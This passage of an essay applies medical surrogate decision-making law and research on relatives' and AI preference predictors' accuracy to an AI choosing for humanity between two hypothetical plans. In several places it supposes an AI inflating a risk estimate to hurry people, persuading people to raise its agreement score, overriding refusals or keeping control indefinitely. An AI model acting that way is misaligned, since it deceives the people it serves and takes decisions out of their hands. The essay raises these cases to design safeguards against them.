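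*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* defends extrapolation against some of these criticisms. It distinguishes theories that define what is good for someone, which have to be right in every case, from methods that only need to approximate it. An AI can discover that Fred wants the diamond without modelling a perfectly informed Fred. The essay also suggests simulating many versions of a person instead of relying on a single ideal self. These versions would start from different times in her life, develop along different paths, and vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. However, someone must still choose the delegates. If most had learned only enough to reach a weight of 0.6, a simple vote would favour plan A, and if most had reached 0.5, it would favour plan B.

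### Serving ants on their own terms

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers the problem from the position of the more capable mind. He imagines humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is good for them. These humans explain how things turned out in a series of mock memoirs.

In one memoir, the humans perform only tasks that ants can grasp. They build bridges and spear anteaters but never develop medicine, so they can do nothing when disease kills the ants. In another, they have studied disease but may take only actions that an ant could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. Looser rules also have strange results. When humans may do anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged, they fill the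 galaxy with laboratories to defend it, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is.

The last memoir is a parody of substituted judgment. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, since ants that understood relativity would have to be different from actual ants.

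The antifungal treatment seems different from the spaceship, though. Ants already work to keep their colonies alive, and the treatment would serve that aim by means they cannot understand, so the humans can justify it without imagining an ant that knows chemistry. The spaceship serves an aim that no ant has ever had. Similarly, an AI acting for people could make a reasonable case for a cure that nobody understands, because people already want to be healthy. It could not make that case for plan B's unfamiliar goods. If plan B also cured diseases, the AI could justify the cures by people's present wishes, provided it didn't use them as an excuse to bring in the rest of the plan.

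Unlike ants, people can also discuss and revise what they value, and tell the AI when it has misunderstood them. Conitzer allows that future AI may not be as far above humans as humans are above ants, in which case people could still contribute usefully to its decisions, with enough effort and help. He sees no good reason to be confident of this.

He also considers what the Council might do if it gave up on counterfactual preferences. It could maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. The ants might do quite well, but the Council would then be acting mainly on its own view of what is good for ants.

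## How accurately relatives and AI systems predict a person's choices

For ordinary medical decisions, researchers can test how well surrogates predict a patient's choices by studying patients who still have capacity, since incapacitated patients can't say what they would choose. A researcher might ask a patient whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if she were in a coma she was unlikely to wake from. Her daughter separately hears the same scenario and predicts her answer. The daughter's accuracy is the share of questions on which her prediction matches her mother's answer.

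Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 of these studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers to 151 scenarios. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Surrogates may do worse in real decisions because, as Shalowitz and colleagues point out in their later essay, a grieving relative in a hospital may reason less clearly than a volunteer in a study.

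*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no more reliable than chance, which understates their accuracy if chance means a coin toss. The same article cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, and the studies of advance directives also found that preferences shift. Some wrong predictions by relatives may therefore reflect the patient's uncertainty rather than the relative's ignorance.

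### Why relatives get it wrong

*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomised trial in which reading a patient's advance directive, with or without discussing it with the patient, did not make surrogates' predictions significantly more accurate for any illness or treatment. The trial included 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses. One group did this unaided, and the other four first read a directive that the patient had completed, either a list of choices for particular scenarios or a statement of values. Two of those four groups also discussed the directive with the patient.

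When the patient had never written a directive before, discussion made some pairs more comfortable and more confident that the surrogate understood the patient. That comfort may be worth having, but accuracy did not improve, so a surrogate's feeling that she understands the patient is weak evidence that she does.

Relatives who don't know what a patient wants often assume the patient shares their own preferences, a tendency called projection. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, asked both partners in 12 older English couples to make treatment decisions for themselves and for each other, and then interviewed them. Nearly everyone intended to do what their partner would want, but when they were unsure, some chose what they would want for themselves.

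Surrogates who assume that the patient wants what they would want are often right. A couple together for forty years may well agree about ventilators, and if most people want a treatment, a husband who wants it will usually be right to assume that his wife does too. This assumption fails patients with unusual views, who most need a surrogate who knows them.

The couples also made a different kind of error. Each participant imagined a fatal illness and a burdensome treatment, and said how likely recovery would have to be before they accepted the treatment for themselves and for their partner. If the treatment failed, the patient would die, be bedbound or lose awareness. On average, the chance of recovery they required was about nine percentage points lower for their partner than for themselves. If they had only been projecting, the two figures would have been the same. Earlier experiments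 that Batteux and colleagues cite found that surrogates predict that the other person's preferences are similar to their own, but still choose more cautiously for that person. Twelve couples are very few, but the result suggests that better predictions would not be enough to make surrogates follow a patient's wishes, because surrogates must also be willing to act on those predictions.

### What a high score can hide

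Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 pairs of patients and relatives in a Michigan emergency department for a stroke study also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. The patients had come in for other reasons and imagined having a stroke. Across four scenarios, relatives correctly predicted the patients' choices 76.5% of the time, which looks better than the usual 68%.

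The simplest scenario offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. In 95.5% of pairs both people said yes to the drug, and in 0.5% both said no, so they agreed 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients said yes, and so did 97.5% of the relatives. If the researchers had shuffled the relatives and matched each one with a stranger, the expected rate of agreement would have been almost as high:

0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.951

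A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far the real pairs improved on this, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The value is low because only five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug, and their relatives identified one of the five.

Someone who had never met these patients would have predicted their choices more accurately than the relatives did in all four scenarios by always guessing the more common answer. The table compares the accuracy of these guesses with that of the relatives, using the counts that Bryant and colleagues published.

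| Choice | Relatives' accuracy | Accuracy of giving everyone the commoner answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% (drug) | 0.18 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% (drug) | 0.07 |
| Drug or an ordinary clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% (drug) | 0.11 |
| Drug or an adaptive clinical trial | 49% | 58% (trial) | −0.02 |

Bryant and colleagues warn against relying on kappa here. When almost everyone gives the same answer, kappa depends on a few dissenters and can be low even when agreement is very high. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently and gives 0.96 for the first scenario and about zero for the last. Each statistic is useful for a different question. If a hospital wants to know how often relatives will approve the treatment the patient wants, 96% is reassuring. If it wants to know whether relatives can tell an unusual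 patient from a typical one, it is not encouraging that they predicted only one of the five refusals, though five are too few to settle the matter.

The two trials differed only in how researchers would assign patients to treatments. In the ordinary trial, each patient had an even chance of either treatment. In the adaptive trial, more patients would get whichever treatment was doing better as results came in. This is harder to explain, and Bryant's team suggest that confusion about it may have contributed to the drop in agreement from 74% to 49%. Agreement may also have dropped because patients were more evenly divided about the adaptive trial, so relatives matched fewer of their answers by chance. Measured by kappa, relatives were hardly better than chance even for the ordinary trial, but agreement was high because most people turned it down. Relatives were almost as certain about the adaptive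 trial that they had chosen as the patient would, rating their certainty 7.5 out of ten compared with 7.8 for the ordinary trial.

Errors about individuals can also cancel out. In the first scenario, relatives said yes for 195 patients, the same number who said yes themselves, even though the relatives were wrong about eight people. For a decision that binds everyone, such as the choice between plans A and B, an AI would need accurate totals more than accurate individual answers, and a score for individual accuracy would not show whether its totals were right. In the adaptive trial, predicting the more common answer for every patient would be right for 58% of them, but it would be a bad estimate of public opinion because it would put support for that answer at 100%.

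### Predicting from similar people or from the person herself

A population-based preference predictor predicts that a patient would choose what most people would choose. Shalowitz and colleagues built a simple one in 2007 from surveys of Americans. It predicted that a patient would accept life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. In scenarios from the earlier studies, this rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4%. Both scores are higher than relatives' overall accuracy of 68%, probably because the usable scenarios involved conditions and treatments most people have heard of, such as comas and resuscitation.

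The rule used no information about the individual patient, so it was wrong about everyone who disagreed with the majority. Later designs would add age, sex, religion and other characteristics linked to people's choices. Critics reply that a patient's own values should decide her treatment, and that similar people's preferences are the wrong kind of evidence even when they predict her choice correctly.

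*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalised predictor to meet this criticism. It describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about tube feeding. A population-based predictor might predict that most young women like S would not want it to continue, while a language model further trained on her emails, health records and questionnaire answers might predict that S herself would want it to.

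*Patient preference predictors revisited* (October 2025) reported that nobody had successfully introduced such a predictor into clinical practice. The review attributes this to how researchers have designed the models, as elaborate copies of an advance directive that apply a few general preferences to every situation. Doctors treating a severe brain injury, however, need help with a specific decision that must be made within a limited time.

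The largest test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025). It used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a long-running survey of older Europeans to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on information that hospitals are likely to hold, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. They divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers with models trained on the other four. All three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners, with accuracy reaching 70.6%.

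How impressive that is depends on how many people wanted CPR. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023), which used the same Swiss survey programme, found that 58.6% did. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) weighted the answers to represent the country's older population and found that 65.2% did. Predicting "yes" for everybody would therefore be right about 59 to 65% of the time. The best model probably improved on that by 5 to 12 percentage points, though this is an estimate because the samples are not identical.

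The people whose answers the models had to predict were also poorly informed. Meier and colleagues asked them how likely a 70-year-old was to survive to hospital discharge after receiving CPR outside a hospital. The true figure in Switzerland is below 8%, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct range of 0 to 25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjusting for age, health and other differences. In earlier studies, most patients refused CPR after learning the odds. A model that predicted the survey answers perfectly would therefore predict many choices that people would reverse after a short conversation with a doctor.

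In a smaller experiment, reported in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built ACPAgent, a personalised system that runs on the language model GPT-4o, and asked 15 people in Singapore to train it as their surrogate. Participants entered what they valued in daily life, their goals for care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they decided about CPR before seeing the system's recommendation and reasons. They then said whether they agreed and what the system had missed, and it used these comments in the next round.

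Participants agreed with 65 of ACPAgent's 75 recommendations (86.7%), but in nine of those 65 cases the system had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then agreed with it. ACPAgent matched people's original choices in only 56 of 75 cases (about 75%), so the 86.7% figure measures something different from the accuracy of relatives. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a Singapore project developing the idea for older people who live alone, gives 86.7% as an early prototype's rate of agreement and doesn't mention that some participants changed their minds.

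In those nine cases, participants may have had good reasons for changing their minds. Sim and colleagues think the explanations helped them reflect. But a patient in a coma cannot reconsider, so only the 75% can fairly be compared with relatives' scores, and even then only roughly, because the study had just 15 people. If developers judged an AI by how often people ended up agreeing with it, the AI could also improve its score by becoming more persuasive.

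Language models have not always made good use of personal data. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave several models 20 examples of one person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, and asked them to predict that person's further choices. The examples led to little or no systematic improvement in the predictions. A simple neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted 82% of further decisions, or 76% when people could also express indecision, so the examples contained useful information that the language models did not use. Newer models may do better. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the personalised proposal, is working on a predictor that would learn from a patient's choices in concrete scenarios, and the neural network's accuracy gives some support to that approach.

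### The dispute over personalised predictors

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer critics of their proposal. To show that it could work, they cite an experiment in which an AI interviewed 1,052 people about their lives for two hours each. A language model then used the interviews to simulate their answers to a social survey. The simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp's team write that accuracy of around 85% would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the experiment's 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so the simulations' accuracy was lower. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68%, the same as the average relative. The survey questions were also very different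 from decisions about ventilators.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox doubted the proposal before they helped build the Swiss models. They argue that respecting a patient requires grasping her own reasons, which people can do because they have shared experiences with her. They also worry that a language model would fall back on the most common views in its general training data. This would be a form of projection, like a daughter assuming that the patient shares her opinions. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a patient wants treatment helps even if nobody knows why, and that relatives' low scores suggest they seldom reconstruct the patient's reasons either. Developers can test how far a model falls back on general opinion, which depends on how they train it.

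Earp's team add that a model could give reasons for families to judge, such as an email from 1990 in which John wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that if the email exists, the family should read it themselves, because training a model on it discards the date, the recipient and any sign that John was joking. If no such evidence exists, the model will still produce a fluent answer, possibly in John's style, but based on what people in general say. Marchegiani would instead have software search a patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their source and date, leaving the family and doctors to interpret them.

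This is a better design where the patient left clear statements, because the family can check a quotation, and an empty search result shows how little anyone knows about the patient's wishes. The objection is weaker when the evidence consists of many small choices. None of the 20 kidney choices reveals the person's principles by itself, but together they predicted most of the rest. A pattern is not a value the patient ever expressed, as Marchegiani could answer, but a daughter who says "Mum always put her independence first" is usually relying on a pattern too.

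Other critics object to the data, because people write social media posts for an audience and the posts may show who they would like to be. Earp and colleagues accept this, suggest interviews and questionnaires instead, and note that people also present themselves favourably when they discuss their future care with a doctor. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that official records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. It says that models based on a particular patient's own data should do much better. But if a hospital never asked a patient what she wanted, even a model based on her own data can't learn it from the hospital's files.

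The critics also disagree with Earp's team about how accurate a predictor must be. Some say that it would have to beat relatives by a wide margin to justify its cost and the loss of privacy, and that hospitals should spend the money on advance directives instead. Earp's team reply that decades of promoting directives have achieved little, and that even a predictor no better than relatives would have other uses. Their strongest example is a patient with no relatives, for whom a doctor or court-appointed stranger would otherwise have to guess.

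When a patient does have a family, critics worry that relatives would find a numerical prediction hard to resist, and that a daughter who disagreed with it would feel she had to prove her case. The proposal's defenders would let families decline to use the predictor. They also think disagreement could be useful, because a relative might notice that her own wishes or finances were influencing her. Both effects are possible. Families should discuss a prediction that is wrong for three patients in ten, but an exhausted family may simply accept it.

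The hardest objection to test comes from the philosopher Ben Schwan, who asks whether a predictor should aim at the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues aim at the one that fits her values. But all the accuracy figures come from comparing predictions with what people said they would choose. A predictor that correctly recommended antibiotics for Phillips and Wendler's patient with the needle phobia would be marked wrong. A higher score could therefore mean that the system was copying people's fears and mistakes more accurately, as a perfect score on the Swiss survey would.

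### When nobody can supply the right answer

These experiments are possible because someone with capacity answers the question, and researchers treat that answer as correct. The Swiss respondents were wrong about the odds, but they knew what it means for a heart to stop. With plan B, no person can say whether the AI has predicted correctly, because nobody understands the unfamiliar goods well enough to give an answer worth predicting. If the AI asked people anyway and predicted their replies very accurately, it would only have measured how people respond to a question they don't understand.

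Doctors face a milder version of this problem. Earp and colleagues admit that no method can show for certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted if she left no clear record. They conclude that researchers should compare methods using the best substitutes available, and suggest hypothetical scenarios, which most studies already use, and patients who are close to losing capacity or who later regain it. Researchers would give a predictor only what was recorded before the illness, then compare its output with what the patient said shortly beforehand and after recovering.

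Even in hospitals, asking recovered patients is an imperfect way to check decisions made for them. Illness can change what people care about, so a patient's answer after a stroke may differ from the one she would have given before. Recovered patients are also a biased sample, because those who died after doctors withheld treatment cannot say whether the doctors were right. But a woman who recovers from delirium regains abilities she had before, and she can say whether she would have wanted an operation in terms she already understood.

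The closest equivalent for plan B would be people who had come to understand its goods, perhaps by living with them in a small trial. Unlike the woman with delirium, they would not be returning to an earlier state. Their priorities would probably have changed, so their approval would not show what they would have wanted before. The first volunteers would also tend to be unusually curious or dissatisfied with their lives. If many of them were in distress, others could still recognise that and stop the trial, but reports of happiness would be much weaker evidence that the AI had predicted other people's choices correctly.

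The other substitute is to test the AI on simpler questions and assume that its accuracy carries over. The stroke study is a reason for caution. Relatives' agreement with patients fell by a third between two versions of one trial, but their certainty hardly changed. An AI's confidence might match its accuracy much better than relatives' confidence does. Researchers could check this on questions people understand, but they would have to assume it holds for the rest.

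A more basic difficulty arises in the scoring example from the discussion of substituted judgment. Suppose two AI systems have each predicted thousands of people's decisions about work, family and health without error. One estimates that people who understood plan B would give the familiar good a weight of 0.6, so it recommends plan A. The other estimates 0.5 and recommends plan B. Their records cannot show which estimate is right, because none of the decisions they predicted involved the unfamiliar good.

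Researchers could learn more from the simpler questions by also testing how well an AI predicts the effects of learning. They could start with CPR, where the AI would predict what each person will say after hearing the true survival rate. A doctor would then explain the rate, and the researchers would compare the new answers with the predictions. Later tests could cover harder subjects that take weeks or years to learn. Someone other than the AI would have to do the teaching, because an AI that did both could steer people towards its own predictions, much as ACPAgent's explanations changed some participants' minds.

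Such a test would come closer to substituted judgment than any existing experiment, because it would compare the AI's prediction with what people choose once they understand. If an AI did well on many subjects, people would have some reason to trust its predictions about things they could learn but haven't had time to. But no amount of teaching would let people understand plan B's goods, so the test could never include a case like them. The AI's success would be evidence about plan B only if people's values respond in much the same way to concepts they can't learn as to concepts they can, and no experiment on people as they are now could establish that.

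## Best interests and the safeguards against paternalism

Nobody can test an AI's prediction of what people would choose if they understood plan B, so the AI might instead assess which plan is better for them. A surrogate does much the same when she turns to best interests, the standard of last resort. Courts have sometimes taken a patient's best interests to mean what a sensible outsider would call good for her, and sometimes what is good for her given the things she cares about.

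### Three tests for withdrawing treatment

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Matter of Conroy* (1985) concerned an 84-year-old nursing-home resident whose nephew, who was also her guardian, wanted her feeding tube removed. Claire Conroy had severe dementia, could not speak, and lay curled up in bed, unable to change position. Unlike Karen Quinlan, she was awake. She sometimes moaned when staff moved her or fed her through the tube, and sometimes smiled when they combed her hair. Two doctors testified that without the tube she would die of dehydration in about a week. One of them thought she might be in a great deal of pain, but called it "an open question" whether she felt any.

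The court set out three tests for withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from patients like her, who have severe and permanent impairments and perhaps a year to live. Under the subjective test, it must be clear that this particular patient would have refused the treatment. This is substituted judgment with a demanding standard of proof, and the court ruled out asking what a reasonable or average person would choose. It also admitted that it had been wrong in *Quinlan* to disregard Karen's remarks to her friends.

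The other two are best-interests tests. The limited-objective test accepts weaker evidence of the patient's wishes, such as a casual reaction to someone else's illness, as long as it is trustworthy. But the patient must also be in unavoidable pain that markedly outweighs any pleasure or satisfaction she still gets from life. The pure-objective test requires no evidence of her wishes, but her pain must be so severe that continuing the treatment would be inhumane. Even then, doctors may not stop treatment if she once said she wanted to live regardless of pain.

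So the less a surrogate knows about the patient's wishes, the more the patient must be suffering before treatment can be stopped. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let anyone consider the patient's value to society, or decide that her life was not worth living because they thought its quality was poor. It feared that such a power would harm isolated people with disabilities. If the evidence was unclear, treatment had to continue. Doctors could not say whether Conroy felt pain, so her nephew would have had great difficulty satisfying either objective test.

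An AI limited to the pure-objective test could cure an agonising disease without asking anyone's opinion, but it could not introduce plan B's unfamiliar goods, because nobody is in pain for lack of them. The court's rule for unclear cases is harder to apply to the plans. The judges in *Cruzan* reasoned that wrongly continuing treatment is usually safer than wrongly stopping it. Plan A seems equivalent to continuing treatment because it keeps what people know, but they cannot see its risks, so they can't tell whether they could still change course after choosing it.

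### The patient's point of view

English judges have come to give more weight to the patient's own point of view when deciding what is in the patient's best interests. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). Mr James, who was 68, entered hospital in May 2012, where he caught an infection, was put on a ventilator, and later had a stroke. By September he lacked the capacity to decide about his treatment, though he seemed to recognise his family and enjoy their visits. The hospital asked a judge to declare that it could withhold painful treatments such as CPR if he got worse. His family thought he would want to go on living.

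The trial judge refused the hospital's request. The Court of Appeal reversed this decision in December, when James was much sicker, and he died ten days later. His widow appealed because the two courts had understood his best interests so differently. The Court of Appeal had asked whether treatment would improve his general health, and what a reasonable patient would think of it.

Lady Hale, writing for all five Supreme Court judges, rejected both approaches. A treatment could benefit James if it let him resume a life he would regard as worthwhile, even if it did nothing for the underlying disease. In a 2013 summary of the case, the barristers' chambers 39 Essex quote her as writing that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". She added that his wishes need not prevail, because even patients with capacity can't make a doctor give treatment, and James's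 earlier views might have changed under the strain of his illness. By December he had little prospect of regaining even his previous quality of life, so the Court of Appeal had reached the right result despite its flawed reasoning.

After this judgment, best interests can look a lot like substituted judgment. The government's notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* distinguish the two, describing best interests as an objective test in which no factor has priority. Coggon (2016), in *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests*, argues that a patient's considered values, if known, should count for as much as they would if she had capacity. He thinks judges have resisted this partly because they exaggerate what patients with capacity can insist on. As an example of the better approach, he cites a 2015 case about a woman in a minimally conscious state. The judge ended her treatment because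 he thought it disrespectful to preserve her in a way "she would regard as grotesque".

If Coggon is right, an outsider's view of welfare is needed mainly for patients whose values nobody can discover. The population facing plans A and B is partly in that group. In the scoring example, people gave the familiar good a weight of 0.7, and plan A won. Under Lady Hale's approach, the AI could not lower this weight to 0.5 just because it valued the unfamiliar good more highly. But people's values don't really include a weight for a good they have no concept of. For that good, the AI would have only an outsider's view, and the New Jersey judges allowed outsiders to act on little besides severe pain.

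Combining the two approaches would give almost no weight to plan B's main attraction. Plan B's defenders could fairly object that the same reasoning would have kept novels from people without language. The combination may well deprive people of something very valuable. Its advantage is that the AI could not justify imposing a whole way of life by pointing to a benefit that only the AI can recognize.

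### The checklist

Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out the steps that anyone deciding for another person must take to work out that person's best interests, but it doesn't define the term. Suppose a man with dementia has fallen three times at home, and his son, whom he appointed as his surrogate, has to decide whether his father should move to a care home.

The son may not decide merely on the basis of his father's age, appearance or diagnosis. He has to consider whether his father is likely to regain the capacity to make this decision, and when. For instance, an infection that antibiotics might clear could be adding to his father's confusion. As far as he reasonably can, the son must encourage his father to take part in the decision and help him become better able to do so.

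He then considers his father's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything his father wrote down while he had capacity. He must also consider the beliefs and values that would have influenced his father, and anything else his father would probably have thought about, such as the effect on the family. Where practicable and appropriate, he consults the people who care for his father and anyone his father named. If the decision were about life-sustaining treatment, he could not be motivated by a desire to bring about his father's death.

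Once the son has taken these steps, he complies with the law if he reasonably believes his choice is in his father's best interests, even if he is wrong. The Act leaves him to decide how much each consideration matters, and a conscientious brother could take the same steps and reach the opposite answer.

An AI choosing between plans A and B could also take every step on the checklist and then pick either plan. The checklist would still be useful, because people could verify whom the AI consulted, whether it reported their wishes accurately, and whether it ignored a petition. But they could not judge how it had weighed those wishes and any petition against goods they don't understand.

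Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using AI preference predictors to help human surrogates make best-interests decisions faster, more accurately and more consistently, particularly in intensive care, where such decisions are common. They argue that these tools could be valuable there even if critics are right to object to the predictors' use of information about other people.

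They have a good case when the information is about what usually happens, such as how patients adapt to a disability. Predicting what the typical patient would want is more doubtful in England, because it comes close to the "reasonable patient" test that Lady Hale rejected. Accuracy is also harder to measure for best interests than for substituted judgment, because no one can supply a correct answer about what is best for a patient. In substituted judgment, researchers can compare a predicted choice with the patient's own answer.

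### Help before judgment

The Act's general principles also limit when and how anyone may decide for somebody else. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed. This requires supported decision-making, which means helping a person make and communicate her own decision. For example, she might choose a trusted friend to assist her, or a bank might provide a sign-language interpreter so that she can open an account (Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, *General comment No. 1*, 2014).

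How much help is practicable depends on who is giving it. A hospital can't spend ten years teaching a patient biochemistry, but an AI might be able to give every adult a private tutor for that long. An AI able to compare plans A and B would therefore owe people far more help than any human surrogate could give. In the invented case, the best experts still did not understand after a year, but the AI would also have to show that ten years of teaching would fail, or that people could not safely wait that long.

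Help can also become control. The UN committee counts fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence by a supporter. People would recognise a threat from an AI, but would struggle to notice deception about a subject they don't understand. The committee also wants people to be free to refuse support and to change supporters at any time. People would have little of that freedom under plan B if only one company's AI could teach the subject.

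### Unwise choices

Coggon discusses the English case of Ms B, which illustrates the principle that an unwise decision is not proof of incapacity. Ms B refused treatment that was keeping her alive, though her carers sincerely believed she would come to value her life if she gave it time. The court held that she had capacity and that her own view of her interests had to prevail. An AI convinced that people would be grateful for plan B after living under it is in much the same position as those carers. Even a correct prediction would not give it the right to overrule people who are able to decide.

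Judges don't always follow this principle. Coggon argues that judges in anorexia cases have effectively treated the patient's refusal of food as proof that she lacks capacity. He also suspects that a Jehovah's Witness's consent to a blood transfusion would be respected more readily than her refusal, even if only the refusal reflected her faith.

The same bias could affect a finding about whether people understand plan B. If people voted for the plan, its developers would have no reason to ask whether the voters had understood it. To guard against this, whoever assesses people's understanding should publish the result before the vote. A finding that people understand too little to decide should apply whether they approve or reject the plan.

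### Waiting, and what it costs

The son has to ask when his father might regain capacity because, as the government's notes explain, it may be possible to put off the decision until then. If it can't wait, the chance of recovery can still affect what he decides. He might arrange a month in a care home for his father and keep the house instead of selling it.

While a dispute is before a court, English law also lets doctors give life-sustaining treatment and do whatever they reasonably believe is necessary to prevent a serious deterioration, even if an appointed surrogate has refused it. This keeps the patient alive and leaves the disputed question to the judge. In an emergency, an AI could have a similarly limited power to do what was needed to prevent a disaster and keep both plans available. It would then have to return the decision to the people.

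Some invented numbers show what waiting could cost. Suppose that under present arrangements there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that plan B would prevent. The chance of at least one disaster during a delay is then:

Ten years: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

Thirty years: 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

People could decide for themselves whether ten years of learning was worth a one-in-ten risk of disaster, even if they didn't understand plan B. But they would have to trust the estimate of 1% a year. If the AI told them the annual risk was 10%, the risk over ten years would come to about 65%, and waiting would look reckless. A second doctor can check how fast gangrene is spreading up a patient's leg, but if only the AI can assess the danger, it can shorten the time people have to learn by reporting a higher number.

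Waiting is therefore safest when people can investigate the threat, as they can with a disease or a failing dam. When they cannot, they could still limit in advance what the AI may do based on its own warning.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people should use AI to gain the time and safety to work out what they want, and to grow into the people they want to be, before they make important decisions. He made this point in a discussion that compared humanity to a child playing in a sandpit while an adult keeps danger away. Christiano replied that the comparison leaves out the rest of the world, where others are building armies and seizing resources, so the child will inherit nothing unless the parent fights for it.

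Unless the competing parties agree to hold back, the AI would have to acquire resources for people and hand them over later. Christiano doesn't expect this to be much harder than acquiring them for itself, if developers can build a competent AI that wants to help. He sees another problem when several children are playing together, because the parent's choices will affect whose preferences eventually count.

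Under Christiano's proposal, an AI that postponed the choice between plans A and B might still have to make hundreds of decisions about defence and investment in the meantime, and people might not understand those either. After becoming much more powerful, it would also need to return what it had gained.

Unlike most children, people might never become able to make the choice, and the AI could then remain in charge indefinitely. A defender could reply that people can benefit from the delay without understanding plan B. After watching the AI handle smaller matters for twenty years, they would be better able to decide how much to trust it with this one.

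### The less restrictive option

Before acting for someone, a surrogate must consider whether a less restrictive course would achieve the purpose as effectively. If the purpose of the care home is to prevent falls, the son should first consider handrails, an alarm and a daily visit from a carer.

An AI could look for similar alternatives to imposing plan B on everyone. It could introduce the plan's cures separately, offer the rest of the plan to volunteers, or proceed in stages that people could reverse. It would have to explain why none of these was good enough before it proposed anything more sweeping.

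The safeguard's effect depends on how the AI describes the purpose. If the purpose is to cure disease, many less restrictive options may work, but if it is to give everyone plan B's unfamiliar goods, only plan B will achieve it, and the safeguard rules out nothing. The people affected should therefore state the purpose, in terms they understand, before the AI compares ways of achieving it.

Even then, people may misjudge which option restricts them least. They would notice a ban on travel, but not that plan A had permanently closed off possibilities they have no concept of. If the AI believes a plan would do this, it should tell them. They would then have to decide how much weight to give a warning they couldn't check, as they would with its warnings of disaster.

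### Taking part and resisting

The son still has a duty to involve his father even if the father clearly lacks the capacity to choose where to live. The father can still visit two homes, say which he prefers, and decide what to take with him. Similarly, people who could not compare plans A and B as a whole could choose how fast any change happened, where it started, and what would make it stop. The AI would have to treat these choices as binding, because people would not really be taking part if it recorded their choices and then did what it had already planned.

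A patient's present wishes count even if she expresses them only through behaviour. Claire Conroy pulled at her bandages, catheter and feeding tube. She may have wanted the tube removed, or it may just have irritated her, and no one could ask her which. Surrogates sometimes discount resistance because it may not express any decision. An AI could not discount resistance for that reason if millions of people voted against plan B, gave their reasons and refused to cooperate.

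English law also limits restraint. A carer may use or threaten force against a person's resistance, or restrict her movement, only if the carer reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent harm to her. The restraint must also be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. The same limits bind an appointed surrogate. Taking away the person's liberty altogether generally requires a court order or another formal authorisation.

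These rules allow restraint to prevent harm, but not to improve somebody's life. The son might be justified in holding his father back from a busy road, but not in dragging him to a concert he would probably enjoy. An AI bound by the same rules could force plan B on people only to prevent harm, never for its unfamiliar benefits, and would have to say what the harm was and how likely it was.

The AI might try to avoid this limit by describing life without those goods as harmful. To prevent this, the rule would need a fixed baseline, and the obvious choice is the life people have now. Missing an improvement would then not count as harm, but losing health or freedom would. The AI could still argue for force by claiming to foresee a catastrophe, so the rule restrains an honest AI much better than a dishonest one.

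### The case for abolishing best interests

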